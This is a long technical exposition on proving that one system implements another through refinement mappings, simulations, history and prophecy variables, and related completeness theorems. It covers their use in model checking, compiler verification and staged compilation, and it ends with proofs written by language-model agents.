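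For the drinks machine that counts sales, we link idle to the set {(idle, n)} for each n, and paid to {(tea-only, n), (coffee-only, n)} for each n. When C accepts a coin, A can reach both members of the new set from (idle, n). When C serves tea, A can reach (idle, n + 1) from (tea-only, n), and FB2 does not require (coffee-only, n) to lead anywhere. The proof moves forward from one set to the next, but at each step we work backwards from every state in the new set to find a state in the old set that leads to it.

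Nils Klarlund and Fred Schneider introduced these relations. Lynch and Vaandrager show that such a relation exists exactly when there is an intermediate system M of the kind described above. To build M from the relation, they use the sets as M's states and let M step from S to T whenever every member of T has a suitable predecessor in S. C then has a forward simulation to M, and linking each set to its members gives a backward simulation from M to A. Covering infinite traces requires each set to be finite, but a state of C may be linked to infinitely many sets, as idle is here.

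A backward-forward simulation combines the two methods in the reverse order. Every state of C must be linked to at least one set of A's states, and every set linked to a start state of C must contain a start state of A. If C steps from s to t, and t is linked to a set T, then s must be linked to some set S such that A can get from every member of S to some member of T with the same visible effect.

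For finite traces, the two orders are equally powerful. We can turn a forward-backward simulation into a backward-forward simulation by linking each state s instead to every set that contains at least one member of each set originally linked to s.

The orders differ for infinite traces, where the reverse order requires each state of C to have links to only finitely many sets. In an example from Lynch and Vaandrager, C performs the action *0* any number of times and then one action labelled with a positive number. A can do the same, but at its kth *0* it may commit to the number k. If it has not committed after k zeros, it can perform only numbers greater than k. After k zeros, A could therefore be in any of k + 1 states: uncommitted, or committed to one of 1, 2, …, k.

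A forward-backward simulation links C's initial state to each of these finite sets, one for every k. In the reverse order, each number n that C may perform needs a set of states from which A can perform n. This set must contain the state committed to n, because A can be in each uncommitted state only after a fixed number of zeros, whereas C may have performed any number of them. The set cannot contain a state committed to any other number. Different numbers therefore need different sets, so C's initial state would have infinitely many links.

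Proofs in the reverse order also do not always combine. Even if there are finite proofs of this kind from C to M and from M to A, there may be none from C to A.

### The theorem for state machines

Abadi and Lamport's specifications may include liveness requirements, expressed as a supplementary property, and their theorem needs three conditions. Automata have no supplementary property, so the theorem for automata needs only one condition on A.

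For a specification S, let Q(S) be the set of sequences that its state machine permits, and P(S) the set of those that also satisfy its supplementary property. P(S) is thus the set of complete behaviours of S. Let O(S) be the set of its visible behaviours. For any set P, let cl(P) be the set of infinite sequences each of whose finite prefixes is also a prefix of some sequence in P. The theorem's conditions are:

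- **C is machine closed:** Q(C) = cl(P(C)). Any finite run that C's state machine permits can continue in a way that satisfies the supplementary property.
- **A has finite invisible nondeterminism.** The first n states of any visible behaviour are compatible with only finitely many internal courses, not counting repeated states. In symbols, for every e in O(A) and every n, the set {♮(σ|m) : σ ∈ P(A), m > 0, vis(σ|m) ≃ e|n} is finite. Here σ|m is the first m states of σ, vis keeps only their external parts, ≃ means "equal apart from stuttering", and ♮ removes repeated states.
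- **A is internally continuous:** if σ ∈ cl(P(A)) and vis(σ) ∈ O(A), then σ ∈ P(A). If A forbids a complete sequence, we can detect this from its visible part, which may be infinite, or from some finite part of the whole sequence.

If C implements A and these conditions hold, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to C so that the extended system has a refinement mapping to A.

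The history variable h is the sequence of all C's states so far. Its permitted values are the finite prefixes of complete behaviours of C. Each step of C appends the new state to h. H4 requires the longer sequence to be a permitted value, and machine closure guarantees that it is.

**The prophecy variable.** Let p be a finite prefix of a complete behaviour of A, without repeated states, whose visible part agrees with h apart from stuttering. Every h has at least one such p, because h begins a behaviour of C and A has a behaviour that looks the same. Every h has only finitely many, because A has finite invisible nondeterminism. These two facts establish P6.

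Although p is a prophecy variable, it holds a possible past of A. Several pasts may fit what C has done so far, and C's future determines which of them can continue. In the earlier example, a counter stops somewhere from 0 to 9, and A chooses the number k of additions at the start. If the counter has reached 2, p may be the sequence (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), where each pair gives the visible number and the remaining additions. At that point p has eight possible values, one for each final number from 2 to 9.

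To check P4, suppose C takes a step and p′ is a permitted value afterwards. The earlier value p is the longest part of p′ that agrees with the earlier h. If p′ has several more states than p, the extended system adds them one at a time through stuttering steps of C, which the general version of P4 allows.

The refinement mapping f takes (s, h, p) to the last state of p. R1 holds because h and p have the same current external state. R2 holds because p initially contains one initial state of A. R3 holds because each step either leaves p unchanged or adds the next state of a behaviour of A.

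For R4, let σ be the image under f of any behaviour of the extended system. Every finite prefix of σ is a prefix of some complete behaviour of A, so σ ∈ cl(P(A)). The visible part of σ is a visible behaviour of C and therefore of A. By internal continuity, σ is a complete behaviour of A, so it satisfies A's supplementary property.

### When C's liveness requirement does the work of its steps

Suppose A is the hour clock and C has the same display, but C's state machine lets any hour follow any other. C's supplementary property allows the hour to change only as it does on a normal clock. C and A have the same visible behaviours, but C is not machine closed, because its state machine permits a step from 3 to 7 that its supplementary property forbids.

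A refinement mapping would have to leave the display unchanged, so the step from 3 to 7 would map to a step that A does not have. Auxiliary variables do not help, because they are additions to C's state machine and neither H4 nor P4 allows them to remove that step altogether. The remedy is to put the restriction on hours into the state machine.

### A counter with no upper bound

In another example from Abadi and Lamport, A has a visible number i, which starts at 0, and an internal number k, which may start at any natural number. Each step adds 1 to i and subtracts 1 from k, and A cannot take such a step when k = 0. C has no k. It repeatedly adds 1 to i, and its supplementary property requires it to stop eventually. Both systems can count to any natural number and then stop, but neither can count forever.

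C is machine closed because it can stop after any finite run, and A is internally continuous because it has no supplementary requirement. But the first visible state, i = 0, is compatible with infinitely many values of k, so A does not have finite invisible nondeterminism.

No prophecy variable that satisfies P6 can supply k. Such a variable would have only finitely many initial values, so the refinement mapping would give k a largest initial value, K. C can count to K + 1, but the mapped behaviour of A would stop at K or earlier. Adding a history variable first does not help, because it cannot restrict how far C counts.

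A prophecy variable with infinitely many initial values would do no harm here, because it would rule out only endless counting, which C's supplementary property already forbids. One could therefore replace P6 with the requirement that the extended system keep all of C's visible behaviours. The theorem would then no longer need finite invisible nondeterminism or internal continuity. Abadi and Lamport rejected this change because proving the new requirement is the same kind of task as proving implementation.

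The difficulty comes from how A describes its visible behaviours. We could describe the same behaviours with no internal number, using a rule that adds 1 to i and a liveness requirement that i eventually stop changing. The new A would meet both conditions. More generally, a state machine with finite invisible nondeterminism always specifies a visible safety property, and every visible safety property has such a state machine. In the original A, the choice of k imposes a liveness requirement through the state machine.

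The condition can also fail for a trivial reason. Suppose A chooses an internal number at the start and never uses it. A then has infinitely many internal courses, but those in which the number is 0 give all the visible behaviours. The theorem still applies if some subset of A's complete behaviours satisfies both conditions and has the same visible behaviours as A.

### A true-or-false tag

Now let A have a visible number i, which starts at 0 and may rise by 1 at each step, and an internal tag, which is true or false and never changes. A's supplementary property requires the tag to be true if i eventually stops changing, and false if i rises forever. C has only i and may stop or count forever. A and C have the same visible behaviours.

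A has finite invisible nondeterminism because every visible prefix is compatible with only two internal histories. But A is not internally continuous, as shown by the sequence in which i rises forever and the tag is true. A permits the visible part of this sequence, since i may rise forever if the tag is false. A also permits every finite prefix, since i could still stop, but it forbids the complete sequence.

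Suppose, for contradiction, that a refinement mapping exists after we add a prophecy variable to C. For each n, the extended system has a behaviour in which C stops at n, and the mapping must set the tag to true throughout that behaviour. By P6, there are only finitely many predictions for each value of i. By the reasoning behind König's lemma, we can choose infinitely many of these behaviours that agree up to i = 1, then infinitely many of those that agree up to i = 2, and so on. In the limit we get a sequence in which i rises forever and the mapped tag is always true. Since C may count forever, this sequence is a behaviour of the extended system by P5. But its image is not a behaviour of A, so the mapping violates R4. Adding a history variable first does not change the result.

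One can repair A by weakening its supplementary property to allow every sequence that the state machine permits and whose visible part A already allows. This adds no visible behaviours. In the example, the tag no longer has to match whether i stops, and the function that sends i to (i, true) is a refinement mapping. Weakening the property in this way always makes A internally continuous. It can introduce infinite invisible nondeterminism, unless A's state machine alone has finite invisible nondeterminism.

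### Why the safety part can still be proved

Even with the original tag, the function that sends i to (i, true) satisfies R1 to R3 and fails only R4, the liveness condition. More generally, Abadi and Lamport prove that if C implements A, C is machine closed, and A's state machine has finite invisible nondeterminism, then C still implements A after we remove the supplementary property from each.

The proof starts with any visible sequence that C's state machine permits. By machine closure, this sequence is a limit of visible behaviours of C, which agree with it on longer and longer prefixes, apart from stuttering. These behaviours are also visible behaviours of A, so A's state machine permits them. Because A has finite invisible nondeterminism, the visible sequences that its state machine permits form a safety property, which contains the limits of its members. A's state machine therefore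 permits the original sequence too.

Without their supplementary properties, C is automatically machine closed and A internally continuous, so the main theorem gives auxiliary variables and a refinement mapping for the safety part. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

### Jonsson's condition

Later methods weaken or remove the three conditions, but they require proving a property of whole behaviours. Jonsson's version of backward simulation, for example, requires that every infinite execution of C keeps returning to states with finitely many links.

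The unbounded counter meets this condition if C has an internal variable *done* that must eventually become true and then stays true, and i cannot change while *done* is true. We link i to every value of k while *done* is false, and only to k = 0 once *done* is true. Without *done*, the states after C has stopped look the same as those in which it is still counting, so we cannot use this argument.

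Hesselink gives an example in which a concrete number j repeatedly climbs from 0 and falls back to 0. At the start of each climb, the abstract system chooses the number z from which j will fall. Hesselink's proposed backward simulation links j to every z ≥ j, so every state has infinitely many links. We can avoid this by linking j = 0 only to z = 0, and each positive j to every z ≥ j. This smaller relation satisfies the step conditions. It also satisfies Jonsson's condition, because C must fall back to 0 infinitely often and 0 has only one link.

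### Eternity variables

Hesselink instead uses an eternity variable m, which takes an arbitrary value at the start and never changes. A relation R specifies which values of m are compatible with each state of C, and the extended system discards any behaviour in which m ever becomes incompatible. To ensure that this removes no behaviour of C, the prover must show that:

for every behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of C, there is a single value m such that R links every sᵢ to m.

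For the unbounded counter, R can require i ≤ m. Every behaviour eventually stops at some number, which we can use as m. Setting k to m − i then gives a refinement mapping to A. The proof does not use König's lemma, so there may be infinitely many choices of m.

In practice, Hesselink tries to make the statement about whole behaviours almost trivial. For the number that climbs and falls, he adds a history variable that records each value from which j has fallen. The eternity variable is an infinite list, and R requires its first n entries to match the n values recorded so far. In C, recorded values never change and j falls infinitely often, so the records determine a complete list that satisfies R throughout. The rest of the proof concerns only states and steps. He used the method to verify a database interface and checked the proof with the theorem prover NQTHM. Not every proof can use such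 a simple relation R.

Forward simulations, eternity variables and refinement mappings are together complete under one condition, which Hesselink calls preservation of quiescence. It requires each behaviour of C to have a matching behaviour of A that may halt wherever the behaviour of C may halt. This condition is weaker than internal continuity, and the theorem requires neither machine closure nor finite invisible nondeterminism. In the version given here, A may stutter while C takes steps, but not the reverse.

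The tag example fails this condition. When C counts forever, it could instead have halted at any number. The matching behaviour of A has the tag set to false, and A cannot halt with that tag. An eternity variable cannot solve the problem because R applies to one state at a time, and no single state of C shows whether C will ever move again.

Schellhorn uses a similar idea to prove completeness for abstract state machines. He learned of Hesselink's work from a reviewer. He changes C so that it makes all its choices in the initial state. One way is to replace each later choice with a function fixed at the start. The initial state then determines the whole run, and his generalised forward simulation is always enough.

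### Prophecy constants

Lamport and Merz obtain the same effect with ordinary logic. They look for a family of specifications C(n), one for each value n in a set Π. The prover must show that every behaviour of C satisfies C(n) for at least one n, and that each C(n) implements A. The refinement mapping may depend on n. They call n a prophecy constant because its value is fixed throughout a behaviour.

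For the unbounded counter, C(n) is C with the added requirement that i never exceed n. Every behaviour of C stops, so i has some upper bound n in each behaviour. For each n, the mapping sets k to n − i.

A prophecy constant also works for the original tag example. It predicts either that i will stop or that i will rise forever. The mapping sets the tag to true if the prediction is "stop" and to false otherwise. The statement about whole behaviours is obvious here, because every behaviour either stops or does not. Unlike Hesselink's relation R, C(n) may be defined in terms of a complete behaviour, so it can exclude a behaviour that halts under the wrong prediction.

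If C implements A and the language is expressive enough, a refinement mapping always exists with history variables, stuttering variables and prophecy constants. Lamport and Merz adapt the proof from Hesselink. The prophecy constant is an entire behaviour of C, and a history variable counts the steps taken so far. Since C implements A, some behaviour of A looks the same, and the mapping gives the state at the corresponding position in that behaviour. Stuttering variables align the two behaviours and cover the case in which C halts.

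### From existence to a proof that someone can write

The constructions in these theorems assume that C implements A, so a prover cannot use them to find out whether it does. Abadi and Lamport use this assumption to show that a suitable p exists for every h, and Lynch and Vaandrager use the inclusion of finite traces to show that every state of M has a link to A. Someone who built M from a real program and tried to check B1 would have to prove that every finite trace of C is a trace of A, which is the original problem.

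The objection is even stronger for prophecy constants. Lamport and Merz describe their completeness proof as a state-based veneer over an argument about behaviours. A model checker would have to handle states that contain entire infinite behaviours. They add that, in practice, a proof that needs prophecy almost always needs repeated predictions. A single constant would have to encode all of them, which their prophecy variables avoid.

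A usable proof keeps only the information it needs from the trace. For the drinks machine that counts sales, the prover can replace the complete trace in M with the number of sales and whether the customer has paid. The theorem guarantees that the complete trace is enough, but gives no method for finding a shorter replacement.

A refinement mapping can also exist when the conditions of Abadi and Lamport's theorem don't hold. For example, any specification implements itself, and the identity function proves this even if the specification violates all three conditions.

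Finally, a mapping may exist mathematically even if a particular language cannot express it. The general construction needs variables that hold sequences of states, or some way to encode them. Abadi and Lamport's theorem is about sets of behaviours, and they left open which languages could describe the necessary variables and mappings. They noted that a sufficiently expressive language can specify any visible property without internal state, so both conditions on A hold automatically. They also noted that one can invent a language so limited that no specification in it meets those conditions. Lamport and Merz state expressiveness as an assumption of their theorem and say that TLA+ satisfies it.

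## Checking and finding the relation by machine

Computers can check a mapping that a person proposes, and can sometimes search for one. Checking is usually easier than searching.

### Testing a proposed mapping

TLC is a model checker for TLA+, Lamport's specification language. Lamport and Merz apply TLC to the server that reports whether each input is the largest or smallest so far. C stores the set of all inputs, and A stores only the smallest and largest. The user writes the mapping as a substitution that replaces A's two variables with the minimum and maximum of C's set. TLC then checks that every behaviour of C satisfies A's specification after the substitution.

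TLC cannot try every integer, so the user chooses a finite set of inputs. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, C has 37 reachable states and 63 steps. TLC starts at the initial state, follows every possible step, and evaluates the mapping before and after each one. Suppose C has stored {1, 3} and responds to a 2. The mapped minimum and maximum stay at 1 and 3, and both systems answer that 2 is neither the largest nor the smallest input. If a step failed, TLC would display the run that led to it.

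Checking condition R3 by hand requires an invariant to exclude unreachable states, but TLC needs none because it visits only reachable states. However, TLC's result covers only the chosen inputs, so it would miss an error that appears only with four different numbers. In the averaging example, the user must also limit the length of the stored sequence, which would otherwise grow forever. To cover all integers, one can write a proof and check it with TLAPS, a theorem prover for TLA+.

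A successful check of the mapping also doesn't show that an auxiliary variable is harmless. In *Correctness of refinement mapping* (2016), a mailing-list exchange, Ron Pressler asked whether TLC could help with this. He suspected that checking the auxiliary variables was no easier than the original problem. Merz replied that TLC does not check them, and that they are sound because they follow syntactic rules proved correct once and for all. A user who follows the rules for a history variable has nothing further to check.

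The rule for a prophecy variable p leaves one condition to check: each step of C must have a prediction that permits it. TLC can test this on a finite model, but not in a module that already declares p, because C's specification does not define p's values. Lamport and Merz suggest putting the condition in a separate module, or temporarily ending the original module just before p's declaration.

Some systems have too many states for a model checker to visit. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, study three communication protocols of increasing complexity. They model-check only the simplest. For each of the other two, a person has to invent a simulation relation to the next simpler protocol. To check a relation, they take each kind of step in turn and use symbols for arbitrary values, so the number of cases doesn't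 grow with the number of messages a channel can hold. They then combine the two relations to carry an invariant from the simplest protocol to the most complex.

### Finding the largest forward simulation

If C and A both have finitely many states, a computer can find a forward simulation without any proposal. The algorithm works by elimination:

1. List every pair (s, u), where s is a state of C and u is a state of A.
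2. Delete (s, u) if C can step from s to some t and A has no matching move from u to a state v for which (t, v) is still on the list.
3. Repeat until no more pairs fail.
4. Check that every start state of C is still paired with a start state of A.

We can try this on the first pair of drinks machines, in which A chooses the drink on receiving the coin and C leaves the choice until later. There are six pairs:

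| State of C | State of A | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| idle | tea-only | Deleted in round 1: A cannot match *coin* |
| idle | coffee-only | Deleted in round 1: A cannot match *coin* |
| paid | idle | Deleted in round 1: A cannot match *tea* or *coffee* |
| paid | tea-only | Deleted in round 1: A cannot match *coffee* |
| paid | coffee-only | Deleted in round 1: A cannot match *tea* |
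| idle | idle | Deleted in round 2: *coin* leads to pairs that are no longer on the list |

The list is now empty, so no forward simulation from C to A exists. In the other direction, three pairs remain, and they form the refinement mapping from A to C that we found earlier.

The algorithm never deletes a pair that belongs to a forward simulation R. Suppose it did, and consider the first such pair it deleted. By F2, every step from that pair has a match that leads to a pair in R. Those pairs were all still on the list, so the algorithm would not have deleted this one. The pairs that remain at the end satisfy F2, so they form the largest relation that does.

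Suppose C has n states and m steps, and A has N states and M steps. Every round except the last deletes at least one pair, so there are at most nN + 1 rounds. Each round compares each step of C with each step of A at most once, so the total is at most (nN + 1)mM comparisons, which is a polynomial. Practical versions are faster because they recheck only the pairs that a deletion could affect. If A has τ steps, the computer first finds which states A can reach with each visible effect, which also takes polynomial time.

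### Why comparing traces costs more

Deciding trace inclusion is harder because A may be in any of several states after the same trace. The standard method pairs each state of C with the set of all states A could be in. For the drinks machines, it visits only two pairs, idle with {idle} and paid with {tea-only, coffee-only}. In both pairs, some state in the set can match each action C can take, so the method proves trace inclusion where forward simulation failed.

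In the worst case, however, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states of A. If both systems have 30 states, the elimination algorithm starts with 900 pairs, but A has more than a billion sets of states. Trace inclusion between finite systems is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. If A is deterministic, trace inclusion implies that a forward simulation exists, so the elimination algorithm also decides trace inclusion.

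A similar trade-off arises in proving that every run of a system has another run that relates to it in the required way. Beutner and Finkbeiner's *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* describes an approach that treats this as a game. One player builds the first run step by step, and the other responds by building the second. Solving the game takes much less computation than solving the exact problem, but the second player can lose even when a suitable run exists, because the right response may depend on the first player's later moves. Prophecy variables can give the second player the information it needs about those moves.

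### Finding auxiliary variables

If a system has infinitely many states, a computer cannot list all the pairs of them. Researchers have automated the narrower task of adding history and prophecy variables that make an invariant easier to prove.

*Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (Mann, Irfan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an array that starts full of zeros. At each step, the system may write a number below 200 anywhere in the array. It also copies one element to an output d, which starts below 200. We want to prove that d always stays below 200. Induction on this statement alone fails because it does not limit what the array contains. The usual remedy is to add that every element is below 200, but statements about every element are often hard for automatic provers to handle.

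The tool prophic3 adds a history variable h, which records the position that the system read on the previous step, and a prophecy variable p, which holds an arbitrary position that never changes. It then tries to prove "if p = h, then d < 200". This requires an invariant about only the element at position p. Since p can be any position, the proof covers whichever position the system reads. The variable p plays the same role as a prophecy constant.

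To find such variables, prophic3 starts with a simplified system in which reading the array may return anything, and looks for a run that violates the property. If the run breaks a law of arrays, for example by reading back a different value from the one just written, the tool adds the relevant instance of that law. When this instance refers to a position from an earlier step, the tool also adds a history variable and a prophecy variable for that position. It then tries the proof again.

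Mann and colleagues compared prophic3 with three other tools on four sets of benchmarks, with a limit of two hours for each problem. The table counts the correct systems that at least one of these four tools could verify, but that two tools without support for statements about every element could not:

| Benchmark set (size) | prophic3 | quic3 | gspacer | freqhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freqhorn (81) | 66 | 55 | 34 | 65 |
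| quic3 (43) | 41 | 34 | 27 | 0 |
| vizel (33) | 22 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| CHC-COMP 2020 (501) | 42 | 74 | 66 | 4 |
| Total | 171 | 178 | 145 | 69 |

In this category, prophic3 added an average of 1.2 prophecy variables per solved problem. Its success depended heavily on how a program was translated into logic. It solved 41 of the 43 quic3 problems with one translation and only 6 with another. The CHC-COMP set includes the same problems in the less favourable translation, which partly explains the low score there.

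The tool can also run forever. Suppose an array starts full of zeros, and each step reads any element, adds 1 and stores the result anywhere in the array. No element ever becomes negative, but prophic3 cannot prove this with any fixed number of predicted positions. Mann and colleagues suggest that a prophecy variable could instead predict the first position to receive a negative number. *Synthesizing History and Prophecy Variables for Symbolic Model Checking* (2023) describes automatic synthesis as an open problem. It presents further heuristics based on failed proof attempts and tests them on array programs with several loops.

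### What "forward" and "backward" mean for compilers

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof shows that the source program could have done anything the compiled program does. In our terms, the compiled program is the concrete system C and the source program is the abstract system A.

In compiler verification, "forward" and "backward" describe which program takes the step that the other must match. Both kinds of proof move forward in time:

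| Compiler term | Step to match | Program that matches it | Our term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A step of the source | The compiled program | Forward simulation from A to C |
| Backward simulation | A step of the compiled program | The source | Forward simulation from C to A |

The correctness theorem needs a simulation that starts from the machine code, but one that starts from the source is often easier to prove. *Forward vs. Backward Simulation in the Refinement Proof*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, explains that assembly code is awkward to reason about, whereas a source language often has a structure suited to induction. One source instruction may also become several machine instructions. We can match the whole group at once if we start from the source, but if we start from the machine code, we have to say what each intermediate state represents.

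### Turning the proof round

A forward simulation that starts from the source program is enough if the compiled program is deterministic. If the source program never does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero, it either stops or runs forever, with some sequence of inputs and outputs. The simulation shows that the compiled program can do the same. Because the compiled program is deterministic, that is its only behaviour, and the source allows it.

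Inputs need more care because the program does not choose them. The source might read a 3 in the run we are matching, while the compiled program reads a 7. *Module Simulations*, part of the CompCertTSO compiler's proof, calls a system *receptive* if, whenever it can accept one input value, it can accept any other of the same kind. The argument works if the source is receptive and the compiled program is deterministic apart from its inputs.

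A source program may allow choices that the compiler removes. For example, C does not specify whether f() + g() calls f or g first. If the compiled program always calls f first, it cannot match a source run that starts with g. CompCert's correctness proof therefore shows separately that the compiler may fix an order of evaluation, then uses the easier direction, from source to compiled program, for later stages of compilation. The same method does not work directly for ordinary multithreaded programs, because thread scheduling makes the compiled program nondeterministic.

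### Excluding silent loops

An optimising compiler often deletes useless instructions, so a source step may match no step of the compiled program. Allowing such matches can hide an error. Suppose the source program loops forever without output, and an instruction after the loop prints 1. A faulty compiler deletes the loop, so the compiled program prints 1. We could link every source state in the loop to the compiled state just before printing. Each source step would stay in the loop and match no compiled step, so every check would succeed.

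CompCert excludes this with a measure in a well-founded order, which must decrease whenever a source step matches no compiled step. If the compiler deletes three useless instructions in a row, the measure can be the number of them still to come, which falls from 3 to 0. No measure works for the endless loop, since it would have to decrease forever. A source program that runs forever must therefore correspond to a compiled program that also runs forever. The argument for deriving a backward simulation from a forward one depends on this, because it assumes that the compiled program can reproduce every source behaviour, including one that never ends.

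### Predictions inside a compiler

Many optimisations depend on what a program will do later. For example, a compiler can delete an assignment to x if the program never reads that value. Compilers usually find this out with a backward dataflow analysis, which passes information from later instructions to earlier ones. *Dataflow Analysis With Prophecy and History Variables* (Rinard and Gadient, 2020) proposes treating the results as the values of prophecy variables, so that proofs about them can proceed forwards.

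Rinard (2026) implements this approach in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*. Suppose a program computes x := a + b and then takes one of two branches, only one of which reads x. Nexis can move the assignment into that branch, so the other branch avoids the calculation.

The prophecy variable predicts, for each point in the program, the set of variables whose current values the program may still need. The sets must satisfy certain constraints. For instance, if x is in the set after the assignment x := a + b, then a and b must be in the set before it. Nexis generates a backward analysis that computes the smallest sets satisfying the constraints, along with a proof that they are the smallest. Each set must cover every way the program might continue, whereas an ordinary prophecy variable may make different predictions for different runs from the same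 state.

A history variable records which assignments are still on the move. The mapping between the original and optimised programs then has three cases for each variable x:

- If the program no longer needs x, its values in the two programs may differ.
- If it needs x and an assignment x := e is on the move, x in the original equals the value of e in the optimised program.
- If it needs x and no such assignment is on the move, x has the same value in both.

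With a = 2 and b = 3, x is 5 in the original program just after the assignment. The optimised program has not computed x yet, but a + b is also 5 there. Its later assignment makes the two values of x equal before it reads x.

Rinard proves that if the original program halts, the optimised one halts with the same observable results. He also proves that no other sets satisfying the constraints would make any assignment run less often. However, the optimisation can remove an error by moving a division by zero into a branch that the program does not take. A second optimisation, which avoids repeated calculations, uses six auxiliary variables. It preserves errors but may move an error in front of an endless loop, so a program that used to run forever may now fail. These are the first machine-checked proofs of correctness and optimality for the two optimisations.

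### Correcting predictions by running again

BuildIt, a C++ library for building specialised programming languages, works in two stages. The first runs a program that generates code, and the second runs that code. BuildIt keeps no representation of the whole program that an analysis could work through backwards to find the predictions. Brahmakshatriya, Amarasinghe and Rinard (2026), in *Prophecy Variables, Program Analysis, Binding Times, and Staged Compilation*, therefore have it guess them and repeat the first stage if a guess is wrong.

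In one example, the generated code opens a file, and a prophecy variable predicts whether the code will later write to that file. The initial prediction is "no", so BuildIt generates an instruction to open the file for reading only. If BuildIt then reaches a write instruction, a check fails. BuildIt changes the prediction to "yes" and restarts the first stage, so the new code opens the file for reading and writing. In a refinement proof, a prediction has no effect on the real system, but here it determines which code BuildIt produces.

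In general, the possible predictions form an ordered set with a lowest value. Each prediction starts there, and a failed check raises it just enough to cover what the check requires. If each run of the first stage ends and variable p can rise at most h_p times, the stage runs at most 1 + Σh_p times, summed over all prophecy variables. For example, two yes-or-no predictions need at most three runs.

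The result is always consistent with the program, but there may be no lowest consistent prediction. Suppose the prediction is a subset of {0, 1}. The program skips a check if the prediction contains 0, and otherwise checks that it contains 1. Both {0} and {1} are consistent, but the empty set, the only prediction below both, is not. BuildIt starts with the empty set, which fails the check, and ends with {1}.

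Brahmakshatriya and colleagues used predictions to decide which matrices to copy to a graphics processor. They compared this with copying everything and with unified memory, which moves data when the processor requests it. The table gives the shortest of ten runs for multiplying two square matrices, in microseconds:

| | Copy everything | Unified memory | Prophecy variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, any size | 9,212 | 8,336 | 38,335 |
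| Multiplication, 64 × 64 | 149 | 239 | 43 |
| Multiplication, 1024 × 1024 | 9,863 | 6,343 | 4,244 |
| Multiplication, 4096 × 4096 | 380,378 | 316,443 | 307,830 |

For the smallest matrices, the generated code was about 5.5 times as fast as with unified memory. But wrong predictions made BuildIt restart the first stage seven times. Compared with copying everything, the generated code saves enough time to make up for this extra work after about 275 multiplications at the smallest size, and after one at the largest.

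In another test, BuildIt used predictions to combine two neural-network operations into one pass over the data, which made the code 1.04 to 1.11 times as fast. In a third use, BuildIt decided which variables belong to which stage so that programmers didn't have to. This can take a lot of computation. In one matrix example, it required 98 restarts, and the first stage took about 0.75 seconds.

BuildIt's correctness proof uses the same reversal as CompCert's. It matches each step of the original program, under the final predictions, with one step of the generated code. Every run of either program has exactly one of three outcomes (it halts, fails or continues forever), so the match also works in the other direction.

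### Relations and proofs written by language models

A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. This makes refinement suitable for language models, since a wrong relation fails the check.

*Event-B Agent* (2026) applies this idea to Event-B, a method for developing a system through a series of increasingly detailed models. A language model reads requirements written in ordinary language, plans the series, and proposes the *gluing invariants* that relate the variables of each model to those of the next. For a queue, one could state that the abstract list has the same elements, in the same order, as the occupied part of the array. The system then generates proof obligations to check each refinement.

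Language models have also written long refinement proofs. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor design refines an instruction set that executes instructions in the order the programmer wrote them, even though the design may execute them in a different order. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof scripts for the proof assistant Rocq. The researchers let the agents change invariants and intermediate lemmas freely, since these do not affect the final theorem, and reviewed about 500 lines of generated definitions by hand.

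An agent also found an error in the researchers' specification of an out-of-order core. The specification handled loads in a way that lost information the proof needed. Another problem was that the in-order instruction set placed a certain kind of write after all the core's earlier writes, but the hardware could make it visible while an earlier write to another address was still waiting. The agent adapted the rule so that the core could promise the write in advance and fulfil the promise when it executed the instruction.

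Claude Code, another coding agent, wrote all of Nexis and its proofs under Rinard's supervision. It also wrote the machine-checked proofs for BuildIt. The BuildIt proofs come to about 10,800 lines, and the definitions add another 2,950. Lean checks that the proofs follow from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs and machines.

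## Evaluating an old goal or requirement in the more detailed system

People often state requirements in terms of the simpler system A because it is easier to understand. They may also assign numbers to its states, such as penalties or scores. Once the more detailed system C replaces A, they need to know what those requirements and numbers mean for C. A refinement mapping f lets them interpret both by mapping each state s of C to a state f(s) of A. If v(u) is the value of a state u of A, then the value of s is v(f(s)).

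Requirements carry over in the same way. Suppose a statement P is true in every reachable state of A. By R2 and R3, f maps every reachable state of C to a reachable state of A, so P(f(s)) is true for every reachable state s of C and needs no separate proof.

If A does not guarantee P, the prover can still translate P and test it on C. In the averaging systems where C stores the sequence of inputs and A stores their count and total, the requirement "A's total is at least 0" becomes "the inputs that C has already processed add up to at least 0". If C has processed 3 and is holding a pending −5, its stored numbers add up to −2, but C still meets the requirement because A would not have added the −5 yet. The requirement fails after the next output, once the −5 has been processed.

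### When the present state is not enough

The kind of proof affects how much one has to know about C to work out the old value. The table gives an example for each kind:

| Proof | State of C | What else one must know | State of A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Stores 3, −2, with −2 pending | Nothing | Total 3 | 3 |
| History variable | Count 2, total 1 | The inputs were 3 and −2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 3 |
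| History variable | Count 2, total 1 | The inputs were 0 and 1 | ⟨0, 1⟩ | 1 |
| Prophecy variable | Paid | The customer will take tea | Tea-only | 10 |
| Prophecy variable | Paid | The customer will take coffee | Coffee-only | 2 |

In the first row, v is A's total, and f calculates it from C's present state.

In the next two rows, v is the largest input so far, which is the largest element of the history variable h. Calculating v while C is running requires an actual record of the past, because h exists only in the proof. This record needs to hold only the largest input so far, not all of h. No record is needed when v is the same for every abstract state that could correspond to C's present state. For example, if v were the sum of A's sequence, both sequences would give 1.

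The last two rows concern the drinks machine, where A chooses the drink on receiving the coin and C leaves the choice to the customer. If A's tea state is worth 10 and its coffee state 2, C's state after the coin has no single old value. A prophecy variable splits this state into one worth 10 and one worth 2, but nobody can tell which applies by inspecting the machine. The value becomes known when the customer takes a drink. If the customer walks away, it stays unknown, because the trace "coin" fits both states of A.

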